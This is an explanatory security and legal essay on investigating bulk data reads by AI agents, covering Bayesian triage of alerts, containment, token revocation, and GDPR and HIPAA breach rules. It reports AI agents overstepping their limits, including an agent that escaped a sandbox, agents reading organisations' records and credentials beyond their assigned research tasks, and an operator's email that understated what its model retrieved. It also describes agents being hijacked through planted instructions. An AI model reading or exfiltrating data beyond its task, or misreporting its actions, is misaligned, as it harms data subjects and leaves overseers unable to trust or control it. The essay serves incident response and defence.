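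That number is a likelihood ratio, which says how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. It is easiest to use with odds. If you write Bayes' theorem once for theft and once for a false alarm, then divide one by the other, the overall probability of the evidence cancels out:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The company has 3.6 real alerts for every 390 false ones, so the odds that an alert is a stolen account start at about 1 to 108. An experienced analyst's verdict of "real" raises them to only about 1 to 31, though stronger clues can raise them much further.

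Suppose the 4,000 reads came through an unregistered client, an application that the company has no record of approving. This happens in 50% of the thefts the detector catches and in 1% of false alarms, so the ratio is 50. The team also finds that the reading was automated but that no agent run on record matches it. This is true of 80% of thefts and 4% of false alarms, a ratio of 20. The calculation is then:

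1/108 × 50 × 20 ≈ 9

The odds are now about 9 to 1 in favour of a stolen account, or roughly 90%. Many people would stop investigating there.

The calculation is valid only if the two clues are independent within each explanation. Among false alarms, those with an unregistered client must be no more likely than the others to lack a matching run. This condition is very unlikely to hold here. About four false alarms a month involve an unregistered client, probably most often because an employee connected an agent without telling anyone. The company doesn't record those agents' runs, so all four will also lack a matching run.

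Counting the cases gives a better answer. Of the 3.6 real alerts, 1.8 involve an unregistered client. If all of those also lack a matching run, the team is comparing 1.8 thefts with 3.9 false alarms, so the odds of theft are about 1 to 2. The missing run added no information once the team knew the client was unregistered, and treating it as separate evidence raised the estimated probability of theft from about one third to 90%.

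The starting odds matter just as much. If only 0.01% of alerts were real, as at the Illinois centre, the same two clues would give odds of about 1 to 10 that an alert was real, even if the clues were independent.

Few companies will have measured these ratios, but it is still useful to ask how often a clue turns up when nothing is wrong. A speed of 200 records a minute is common among both thieves and legitimate agents, so its ratio is close to 1. A password added to the agent's application the day before is much stronger evidence, because when nothing is wrong, somebody can usually confirm why it was added.

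### Keeping all five explanations in play

So far we have considered only two explanations, theft and a false alarm. Axelsson acknowledged that his own two-way division was a simplification, since real intrusions come in several kinds, some easier to detect than others. For the analyst's account, the simplification can be dangerous, because evidence against theft may have no bearing on whether an agent was hijacked.

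Suppose a group of companies has investigated 1,000 automated bursts like the analyst's and knows the cause of each. The companies record every agent run. One theft in ten happens to overlap with a run by the same agent, and half of the dishonest employees use an agent instead of exporting the data themselves.

| Bursts | Agent within its task | Agent beyond its task | Hijacked agent | Stolen account or token | Insider misuse |
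|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 800 | 170 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Those with a matching agent run | 800 | 170 | 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Those with a matching run that read far more than the request covered | 0 | 170 | 4 | 1.5 | 1 |

At first, theft is three times as common as hijacking. Only 10% of the thefts would have a matching run, but all five hijackings would, so among cases with a matching run, hijacking is more than three times as common as theft. A team that closes these cases because "it was only the agent" would close all five hijackings.

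If the account also read far more than the request covered, that rules out an agent working within its task. Overreach accounts for 96% of the remaining cases, but hijacking's share has risen from 0.5% to 2.3%, enough to justify reading the agent's trace. If the reads had stayed within the request, the remaining cases would be 800 honest runs, four cases of insider misuse and one hijacking.

The table may exaggerate the danger. Intezer classed only 0.02% of the alerts that agents set off as real attacks, while 3% of the table's invented bursts involve an attacker or a dishonest employee. A lower starting share of malicious bursts would make every malicious explanation less likely, but a matching run would still reduce the odds of theft much more than the odds of hijacking.

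### The order of investigation

According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every alert is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting for further signals before responding. By investigating, a security team can actively look for those signals, starting with the ones that are quick to check and that distinguish among the most explanations.

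However, the team may have to limit the account's access before it knows the cause of the activity. Help Net Security reports a case in which attackers went from a compromised account to deep system access in 15 minutes, about as long as a person needs to investigate one alert.

The table shows what the team should expect to find at each step under each explanation. The last row marks the pairs that none of the sources can separate.

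| Step | Agent within its task | Agent beyond its task | Hijacked agent | Stolen account or token | Insider misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the credential and client | The agent's usual client, address and credential | The agent's usual client, address and credential | The agent's usual client, address and credential | An unfamiliar client or address, or a new credential | The analyst's own session, or the agent's usual client |
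| 2. Look for a matching agent run | A run that accounts for every read | A run that accounts for every read | A run that changes course after the agent reads planted text | No run, or more reads than the run accounts for | A run on her instructions, or no run if she exported the data herself |
| 3. Check the device | The agent's process, or nothing if it runs elsewhere | The agent's process, or nothing if it runs elsewhere | The agent's process, or nothing if it runs elsewhere | No connection to the database, or signs of remote control | Her browser or export tool, or the agent's process |
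| 4. Compare the records with the task | Nearly all fit | Many don't fit | Many don't fit, but they match the planted instruction | Most fit no assigned task | They may all fit |
| 5. Trace where the data went | The expected report | The expected report, perhaps with surplus data in working files | A destination named in the planted text | A destination the company doesn't know | A personal account or device, or a competitor |
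| 6. Ask the employee through another channel | She confirms the job | She describes a smaller job | She confirms the job but not the extra instruction | She knows nothing about it | She denies it, or gives a reason that doesn't check out |
| **No source separates it from** | **Insider misuse**, if her job needs the same records and none have left the company | **Insider misuse**, if she deliberately worded the request loosely | **Agent beyond its task**, if the text looks like company policy and nobody knows who wrote it | **Insider misuse**, if the thief worked through her laptop and left no sign of remote control | **Each of the explanations named in this row**, under the same conditions |

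The order can change as results come in. If step 1 turns up an unfamiliar client, the team should phone the analyst immediately, because she may say she installed a new agent yesterday. If everything points to the company's own agent, the call can wait until the team has read the instructions she gave it and can compare them with what she says.

### The analyst's case

Suppose the security team works through these steps on the morning after the burst.

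The reads came through the renewals agent's registered application, from an address on the vendor's list, with a credential several months old. These details and the order of the reads both count against a thief working from his own computer. VPN Central's *Salesforce Disables Klue Battlecards App After OAuth Token Abuse* reports that in the theft from Klue's customers, the attackers' scripts listed the kinds of data available and then sent repeated queries, which the security firm ReliaQuest judged to be bulk retrieval and not the integration's normal traffic. The reads in the analyst's log begin with a search for contracts, as the agent's jobs usually do, and the log contains no similar listing of the available data.

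The agent's gateway recorded a run from 02:10 to 02:30 with 4,000 reads, and the database recorded the same 4,000. There are no extra reads that a thief could have made, so theft is now very unlikely.

In the WorkOS case, a similar match established whose agent had copied the data, but not why it did so. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) points out that the researcher said the escape was accidental and WorkOS relayed that account. The analyst's team still has to find out who set her agent's goal.

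The analyst's laptop was asleep from 18:05 until 08:40, and its sensor was working normally before and after. The agent runs on its provider's servers, so the team expected to find nothing on the laptop. The result rules out anyone, including the analyst, using that laptop at 02:10, but she could have given the agent any instruction before she went home.

Her instruction, from 17:30, asked for a report on the 60 customers in her region whose contracts end this quarter. The agent read the records of all 4,000 customers in the region, so it went beyond its task. This also makes hijacking more likely, so the team reads the trace to find where the run went wrong.

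The agent first searched for contracts by end date, and the database returned an error because that field isn't searchable. The agent then listed every customer in the region, read each record and picked out the 60. Before listing the customers, it had read only the analyst's request, the database's own instructions and the error message. No outsider had written any of these, and the agent hadn't loaded any notes from earlier sessions. The team repeats the search in a test environment and gets the same error.

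This is strong evidence of overreach because it explains the extra reads without relying on anything the agent wrote about itself. If a check like this missed one hijacking in ten, the 4 hijackings in the last row of the invented counts would fall to 0.4, compared with 170 cases of overreach, so overreach would be more than 400 times as likely.

The report on 60 customers is in the sales team's usual folder. The 4,000 records also went to the company's own account with the agent's provider, as they would in any run. The agent left a copy of them in a working file. The investigators find no other transfer.

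Relying on the absence of later misuse instead would be a mistake. After the Salesloft Drift theft, Cloudflare (2025) found no suspicious activity involving the access tokens in its stolen text, although the thief had them. Similarly, if someone had copied the analyst's customer list, months might pass before a competitor called the first customer.

**The employee.** A colleague phones the analyst on the number in her personnel file, because a thief who controlled her account could answer an email or a chat message. He asks what work she gave the agent yesterday, and only then tells her what the log shows, so that she can't just agree with his version. She says she needed a report on about 60 renewals for a meeting on Thursday. Her answer matches the instruction, and the meeting is in her manager's calendar. She is surprised to hear that the agent read the whole region's records.

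The best explanation is therefore that the agent went beyond its task. The credential, the run and the matching counts make a thief very unlikely, and the failed search explains the extra reads without assuming any planted text.

Insider misuse is harder to rule out. The analyst might have known that the search would fail and that the agent would leave all 4,000 records in a working file for her to collect later. Nothing suggests that she did, and a competent thief would have had easier ways to get the list. Elastic recommends writing down both explanations when the same evidence supports two. The team can close the case as overreach, note the other possibility, and check who has opened the working file since 02:30.

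## Containment, and when the access is legally a breach

The team that investigated the analyst's account had all morning to work, because the reading had stopped by 02:30. Suppose instead that an alert wakes someone on the security team at 02:15, when the account has read 1,000 records and is still reading. He has to decide whether to step in before he knows which of the five explanations is true. Waiting can be harmful. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* cites an automated campaign in September 2026 in which an attacker gained administrator control of an American high school's network seven minutes after getting in.

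### Four ways to step in

| Measure | What it stops | What may continue | Work it interrupts | Evidence it may destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | Agent within its task, agent beyond its task, hijacked agent, and insider misuse through the agent | A thief using a copied token; the analyst exporting by hand | The agent's jobs, for everyone who shares it | Working memory and temporary files, if pausing shuts the agent down |
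| Revoke the token | The same four, and a thief who has only that token | A thief with her password; the analyst exporting by hand | Every job that uses the token | The record of when she approved the agent and for what |
| Limit export | None completely, but it slows all five | Reading in small amounts | Large jobs, including legitimate ones | Very little |
| Suspend the account | The analyst working by hand, a thief with her password, and usually an agent under her account | An agent with its own identity; tokens that haven't expired | All of her work | Her mailbox and files, if someone deletes the account instead of disabling it |

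Pausing the agent is usually the best first step, because it causes little disruption and helps show whether the agent is making the reads. If the reads continue, something else is making them. If they stop, the agent was probably responsible, though an attacker working inside the agent's environment would also lose access. Before pausing the agent, the team should copy its trace, notes and working files if it can, because some agents' environments are deleted when the run ends.

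Pausing a hijacked agent leaves the planted instruction in the customer message. The next agent to open that message will read the instruction too, so the team should move the message out of the agents' reach and keep a copy.

Revoking the token is a better response to theft, but it doesn't help identify the cause, because the agent and a thief with a copy of the token lose access at the same time. It also prevents the company from watching what the thief does next, though few companies should let someone keep copying customer records to find that out.

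A limit on exports gives the team more time, as a rate limit would have done at WorkOS. At 10 records a minute, the remaining 3,000 would take five hours to export. The limit has to count records, not requests, because one export job can copy thousands of records. The team can also block transfers to unfamiliar destinations, which might keep a hijacked agent from passing on what it has already read.

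Suspending the account is the most disruptive measure. The analyst loses her email and her morning's work even if she did nothing wrong. If she is dishonest, she also learns that someone is investigating her and could delete files from her personal devices, which the company can't search. The team should also copy her laptop before reinstalling it, because reinstalling erases the records on it.

At 02:15, the team could pause the agent and limit exports, though this would delay the renewals report. If the reads continue, or come from an unfamiliar client, the team should revoke the tokens immediately. It can suspend the account if it finds a sign-in that nobody can explain. But if records are already going to an unknown destination, stopping the transfer matters more than saving the agent's memory.

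### Why a password reset may leave an agent connected

Many companies respond to a suspected takeover by resetting the employee's password. This locks out someone who has only the password, but an agent with a delegated token doesn't need the password. Suppose the company resets the analyst's password at 09:00 and the agent's access token expires at 09:20. If the refresh token is still valid, the application uses it to get a new access token. The agent can then keep reading, and so can a thief who has copied the refresh token and the application's secret.

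Whether the reset cancels the refresh token depends on the identity provider. According to Microsoft's documentation, a reset in Entra cancels some tokens but not those issued to a "confidential client", meaning an application that can store its own secret securely. An agent on a provider's server is usually a confidential client. Google's documentation says that a password change cancels a refresh token if the token includes access to Gmail, so an agent with access only to the analyst's Google Drive files could stay connected. An agent that signs in with an application credential doesn't use her password, so the reset doesn't affect its access.

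Revoking the refresh token stops the application from getting new access tokens, but the current one may keep working until it expires. Many services verify a token's signature and expiry time without checking with the identity provider whether it has been revoked. At 200 reads a minute, the application could read another 12,000 records in an hour. Some Microsoft services can react to a revocation within minutes. If a database can't, the team has to block the application in the database itself.

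Resetting the password is worthwhile but not enough on its own. A fuller response also includes revoking the account's tokens and sessions, withdrawing the application's permission, replacing its secret, and removing any credential or second factor that nobody recognises.

The company also has to find out how the credential leaked. In October 2026 the Indian government's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) issued an advisory on unauthorised access by AI agents. It found that agents had recovered and reused the same exposed credential in separate operations, as quoted in Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*. If a working key is still in the history of a public code project, a thief who loses one token can get another. In separate criminal campaigns, intruders came back and attacked on a larger scale after victims had fixed only part of the problem.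 Rediff's *CERT-In issues critical alert over rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that CERT-In advises treating systems as compromised until investigators have "forensically cleared" them.

### When access is a breach under European law

The company may still have to report the reads after stopping them, even if the cause was innocent. Article 4(12) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to results such as the loss or alteration of personal data, or unauthorised disclosure of or access to it, whether "accidental or unlawful". Customers' names and work email addresses are personal data, so the GDPR covers the analyst's database.

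The word "accidental" means that a breach doesn't need an attacker. For example, on 2 April 2025 the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, sent the wrong recipient a document containing other people's personal information, including names, identity numbers and handwritten signatures. apd.cat's *On April 2, the AEPD learned of the leak* (2026) says the recipient reported the mistake the same day, but the AEPD didn't formally notify the breach until 9 September.

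An AI agent can make the same kind of mistake. In 2024 an Otter meeting agent joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation and transcribed a discussion of seven patients. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the agent then emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked there. Ontario has its own health privacy law, but under the European definition this would clearly be an accidental disclosure.

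Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the organisation responsible for the data must notify its regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. It doesn't have to notify if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, but it must keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't report. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 generally requires it to tell those affected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches, so a company should check which version is in force.

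### When the 72 hours start

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says in its *Guidelines 9/2022* that an organisation is aware of a breach when it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a first warning, the organisation may briefly investigate whether a breach has happened, and the 72 hours don't run during that time. It can't delay the investigation to put off the deadline.

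Suppose the analyst's company finds the burst at 09:00 on Wednesday and begins checking. At 15:00 the team finds that an outsider used her token. The 72-hour limit starts then and includes weekends, so the deadline is 15:00 on Saturday. The company can report before it knows who stole the token or how, because Article 33 lets it send what it knows and add the rest later.

Reporting a breach does not amount to admitting an offence. The AEPD (2026) says in a bulletin that notification doesn't necessarily lead to formal proceedings against the organisation. A company therefore has little reason to delay reporting if it is sure an outsider has read the data but can't tell whether they used a stolen token or hijacked the agent.

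### The first Spanish notification involving an agent

The AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, published on 14 September 2026, describes the first breach notified to it in which an AI agent reportedly carried out the attack. The agent looked for weaknesses in generic files and logged in. Without further direction, it then searched the application for a vulnerability and used what it found to alter personal data and access invoices.

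Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* describes the agent as acting on its own, which is true of the steps it took but not of its goal. The AEPD says a third party apparently used the agent as an instrument, and Infobae's *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos analiza un posible ataque ejecutado* (2026) adds that a person chose the target and started the tool. The case therefore resembles a stolen account more than an agent exceeding its task, although the AEPD hasn't said how the agent got a working login.

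All of this comes from the affected organisation's own notification, which the AEPD had not yet analysed. If the account is correct, both the altered data and the access to invoices clearly fit the definition of a breach in Article 4(12), regardless of the agent's independence.

### Three explanations under the GDPR

If the analyst's agent stayed within its task, there was probably no breach. The company had authorised the reading, even though nobody expected the agent to read 4,000 records at 02:10. The company must also have authorised the AI provider that received the records, normally through a data-processing contract. If the analyst connected an agent through her personal account with a provider the company had never approved, the same task could involve an unauthorised disclosure.

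Access by an agent that goes beyond its task is harder to classify. The analyst asked about 60 customers, and nobody asked for the other 3,940 records the agent read. The company could argue that there was no breach of security, because its database permitted every read and the records never left its control. A regulator could reply that database permissions only show what the account was able to read, and that the company had authorized the agent to read less than that.

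Two examples in the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2021* suggest caution before ruling out a breach. In the first, an employee who is about to leave copies customer data that he is allowed to use only for his job. Although his login was valid, the EDPB treats this as a breach that the company should report to the data protection authority. In the second, faulty settings in a spreadsheet let an insurance agent see the data of about two dozen customers who weren't his. He was bound by professional secrecy, reported the error and deleted the file. The EDPB also treats this as a breach, but the company only has to record it.

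The overreaching renewals agent looks more like the second example. If the extra records stayed in a working file that nobody opened, the company could reasonably record the event, delete those records and not notify. But both examples involve people, and neither settles whether a program's reading counts as unauthorised access if no unauthorised person sees the data. The AEPD's newer guidance, *Inteligencia artificial agéntica desde la perspectiva de protección de datos* (2026), doesn't settle it either. It introduces the privacy questions that agents raise, but its stated purpose isn't to assess whether any specific use complies with the law.

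A stolen token is the simplest case. An outsider read personal data without permission, so there was a breach even if the token worked. The company would have to notify unless it could show that the risk to the 4,000 customers was unlikely, which is hard when a stranger has their details. The same reasoning applies to a hijacked agent that sends the records to an attacker.

### HIPAA's presumption of breach

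The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the US law that protects patient information held by most hospitals, doctors and health insurers, and by companies that handle it for them. Suppose the analyst works in a hospital's billing office and the 4,000 records are patient records.

HIPAA's breach rule, section 164.402 of the regulations, starts from a presumption. If someone acquires, accesses, uses or discloses unsecured patient information in a way the privacy rules don't permit, the hospital must treat it as a breach unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. Its assessment has to cover at least four factors. If the agent went beyond its task, they might come out like this:

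1. The nature and extent of the information. Names with treatment dates and medications would count against the hospital, and so would the number of records.
2. Who used the information or received it. The hospital's own agent is much less worrying than an unknown outsider.
3. Whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it. The agent certainly read the records, but the file's access log might show that no person opened the copy.
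4. How far the hospital has reduced the risk. It could delete the surplus copy and get written confirmation that the AI provider has deleted its own.

The hospital might well show a low probability of compromise on those facts, but it has the burden of proof, so it would need the agent's trace and the audit logs. Careless containment can therefore do legal as well as technical harm. A hospital that wipes the agent's environment before copying it may lose the only evidence that nobody else saw the records.

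The rule also makes an exception for unintentional access by a member of the workforce, or by a person acting under the hospital's authority, if the access was in good faith and within the scope of that authority. The information must not then be used or disclosed in a way the rules forbid. A typical case is a billing clerk who opens a misdirected email about a patient, tells the sender and deletes it.

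It isn't clear that an overreaching agent qualifies for the exception. HIPAA's definition of a "person" covers human beings and organisations, not software. The hospital could argue that the analyst was the person and the agent was her tool, so the question is whether she acted in good faith. But the agent made the extra reads by going beyond what she had asked for, so it is hard to say that they were within the scope of authority. The Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces HIPAA, said in 2013 that using more than the minimum necessary information may be a breach. The rule predates workplace agents, and its text doesn't say how the exception applies to them.

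An agent that stays within its task causes no breach if its work is a permitted use, such as billing, and the hospital has the contract HIPAA requires with the AI provider. If someone stole a token and used it, the good-faith exception couldn't apply to the thief, and the presumption of a breach would be very hard to overcome. The hospital would have to tell patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affected 4,000 patients, the hospital would also have to notify the Department of Health and Human Services within the same period, as well as the local news media if more than 500 of the patients lived in one state.

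Under HIPAA, a breach counts as discovered on the first day the hospital knows of it or would have known of it with reasonable diligence. A hospital that ignores an alert for a month may therefore have used up half of the 60 days it has to notify patients.

| Explanation | GDPR | HIPAA, for patient records | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent within its task | Probably no breach, if the company approved the job and the AI provider | No breach, if the use is permitted and the provider has the required contract | Whether a broad approval of an agent authorises every read it chooses to make |
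| Agent beyond its task | Possibly a breach; record it and assess the risk | Possibly a breach; assess the four factors | Whether reading by software alone is unauthorised access, and whether the good-faith exception covers it |
| Stolen token | A breach; notify unless risk is unlikely | Presumed a breach; notify unless compromise is improbable | When the company should have realised that its apparent agent was a thief |

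### Johns Hopkins Bayview

A benign motive may help little once information has left a hospital, as a case at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore shows. The hospital found during an internal review that an employee had uploaded a spreadsheet of patient data to a public AI tool it hadn't approved. CBS News' *Johns Hopkins Bayview warns patients of data breach* (2026) reports that the hospital notified more than 3,100 people. The spreadsheet covered admissions and treatment from May to September 2026 and may have included names, record numbers, medications and the names of staff who treated the patients. It contained no Social Security numbers or financial account information.

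CBS News mentions no thief or autonomous agent, and the employee may only have wanted help with a spreadsheet. But the upload gave patient information to an outside company, so the good-faith exception for access within a hospital would fit poorly. The spreadsheet included September treatment, so the upload happened no earlier than 1 September, at most 51 days before the centre began posting letters on 22 October.

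The centre told the employee to delete the prompt, the conversation and the document from the tool's history, and asked the tool's operator to delete the data too. This sensibly protected the patients and is relevant to HIPAA's fourth factor, but it could also destroy the best evidence of what the employee asked for and whether the tool received anything else. A hospital in this position should export the conversation to a protected store before anyone deletes it.

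### When an outsider finds the access first

Every deadline described so far depends on the organisation discovering the access, or at least having had a fair chance to. When OpenAI's agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics service on 19 June 2026, Services Australia apparently didn't notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

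- **12 August:** OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by this date, during a review of earlier agent runs.
- **10 September, 02:42:** OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.
- **11 September, 14:12:** staff found the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later.
- **14 September:** the security team began testing whether the reported flaw was real.
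- **15 September:** the team confirmed the flaw.

The GDPR doesn't govern this incident, but the dates show why it can be hard to determine when an organisation became aware of a breach. If the service had held Europeans' medical records, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen early on Sunday 13 September if counted from the email's arrival, or on Monday afternoon if counted from when staff read it. Both times are before the team confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The EDPB allows a short investigation before the 72 hours begin, so it might be right to count from Tuesday. A regulator could still ask why the check began only after a weekend, since the email said plainly that a model had run instructions on the server.

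OpenAI said in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. On 28 September it apologised in a post, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) gives the post's fuller list of what the model retrieved, which includes credentials. An agency that had relied on the email might have fixed the flaw and left usable passwords or keys in place.

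OpenAI says the model reached no individual patient records. If that is right, the access would not have been a personal data breach under the GDPR, unless the stolen credentials or files identified people. It could still have been a crime, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a government taskforce is examining whether it broke Australian law, although the agent's assigned task was only to research public spending on medicines.

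Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted more facts. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had learned to inform people even with partial information, and agreed that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents took unintended actions.

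CERT-In's advisory of 15 October describes the same pattern in India. AI companies told the agency that their agents had exceeded their assigned tasks during research and evaluation and had read real organisations' business records, including personal data. ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026) reports that none of the affected organisations had detected the access, but Aryan's later article, *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026), says "most" had no idea. The agents used credentials and settings that the organisations had left exposed, and their activity may have looked like ordinary use.

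Indian organisations must report cyber incidents to CERT-In within six hours of noticing them, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*. That is far stricter than the GDPR's 72-hour limit, but it doesn't help an organisation that never notices the incident. An opinion piece in Eurasia Review points out that the GDPR doesn't create a general duty for every AI laboratory to warn the organisations its agents have entered. It proposes that such a warning include the system reached, the approximate time, the kinds of data, the credential used, how the operator stopped the access and what evidence it kept.

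The organisation needs its own logs to check a warning like that. CERT-In recommends keeping them for at least 180 days, but privacy regulators want companies to hold less data. The law firm LetsLaw's summary, *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*, says the Spanish guidance calls for companies to limit agents' memory and logs, pseudonymise records and set retention periods. A company that keeps only the token identifiers, times and record numbers can still tell a regulator which 4,000 people's records the analyst's account read.
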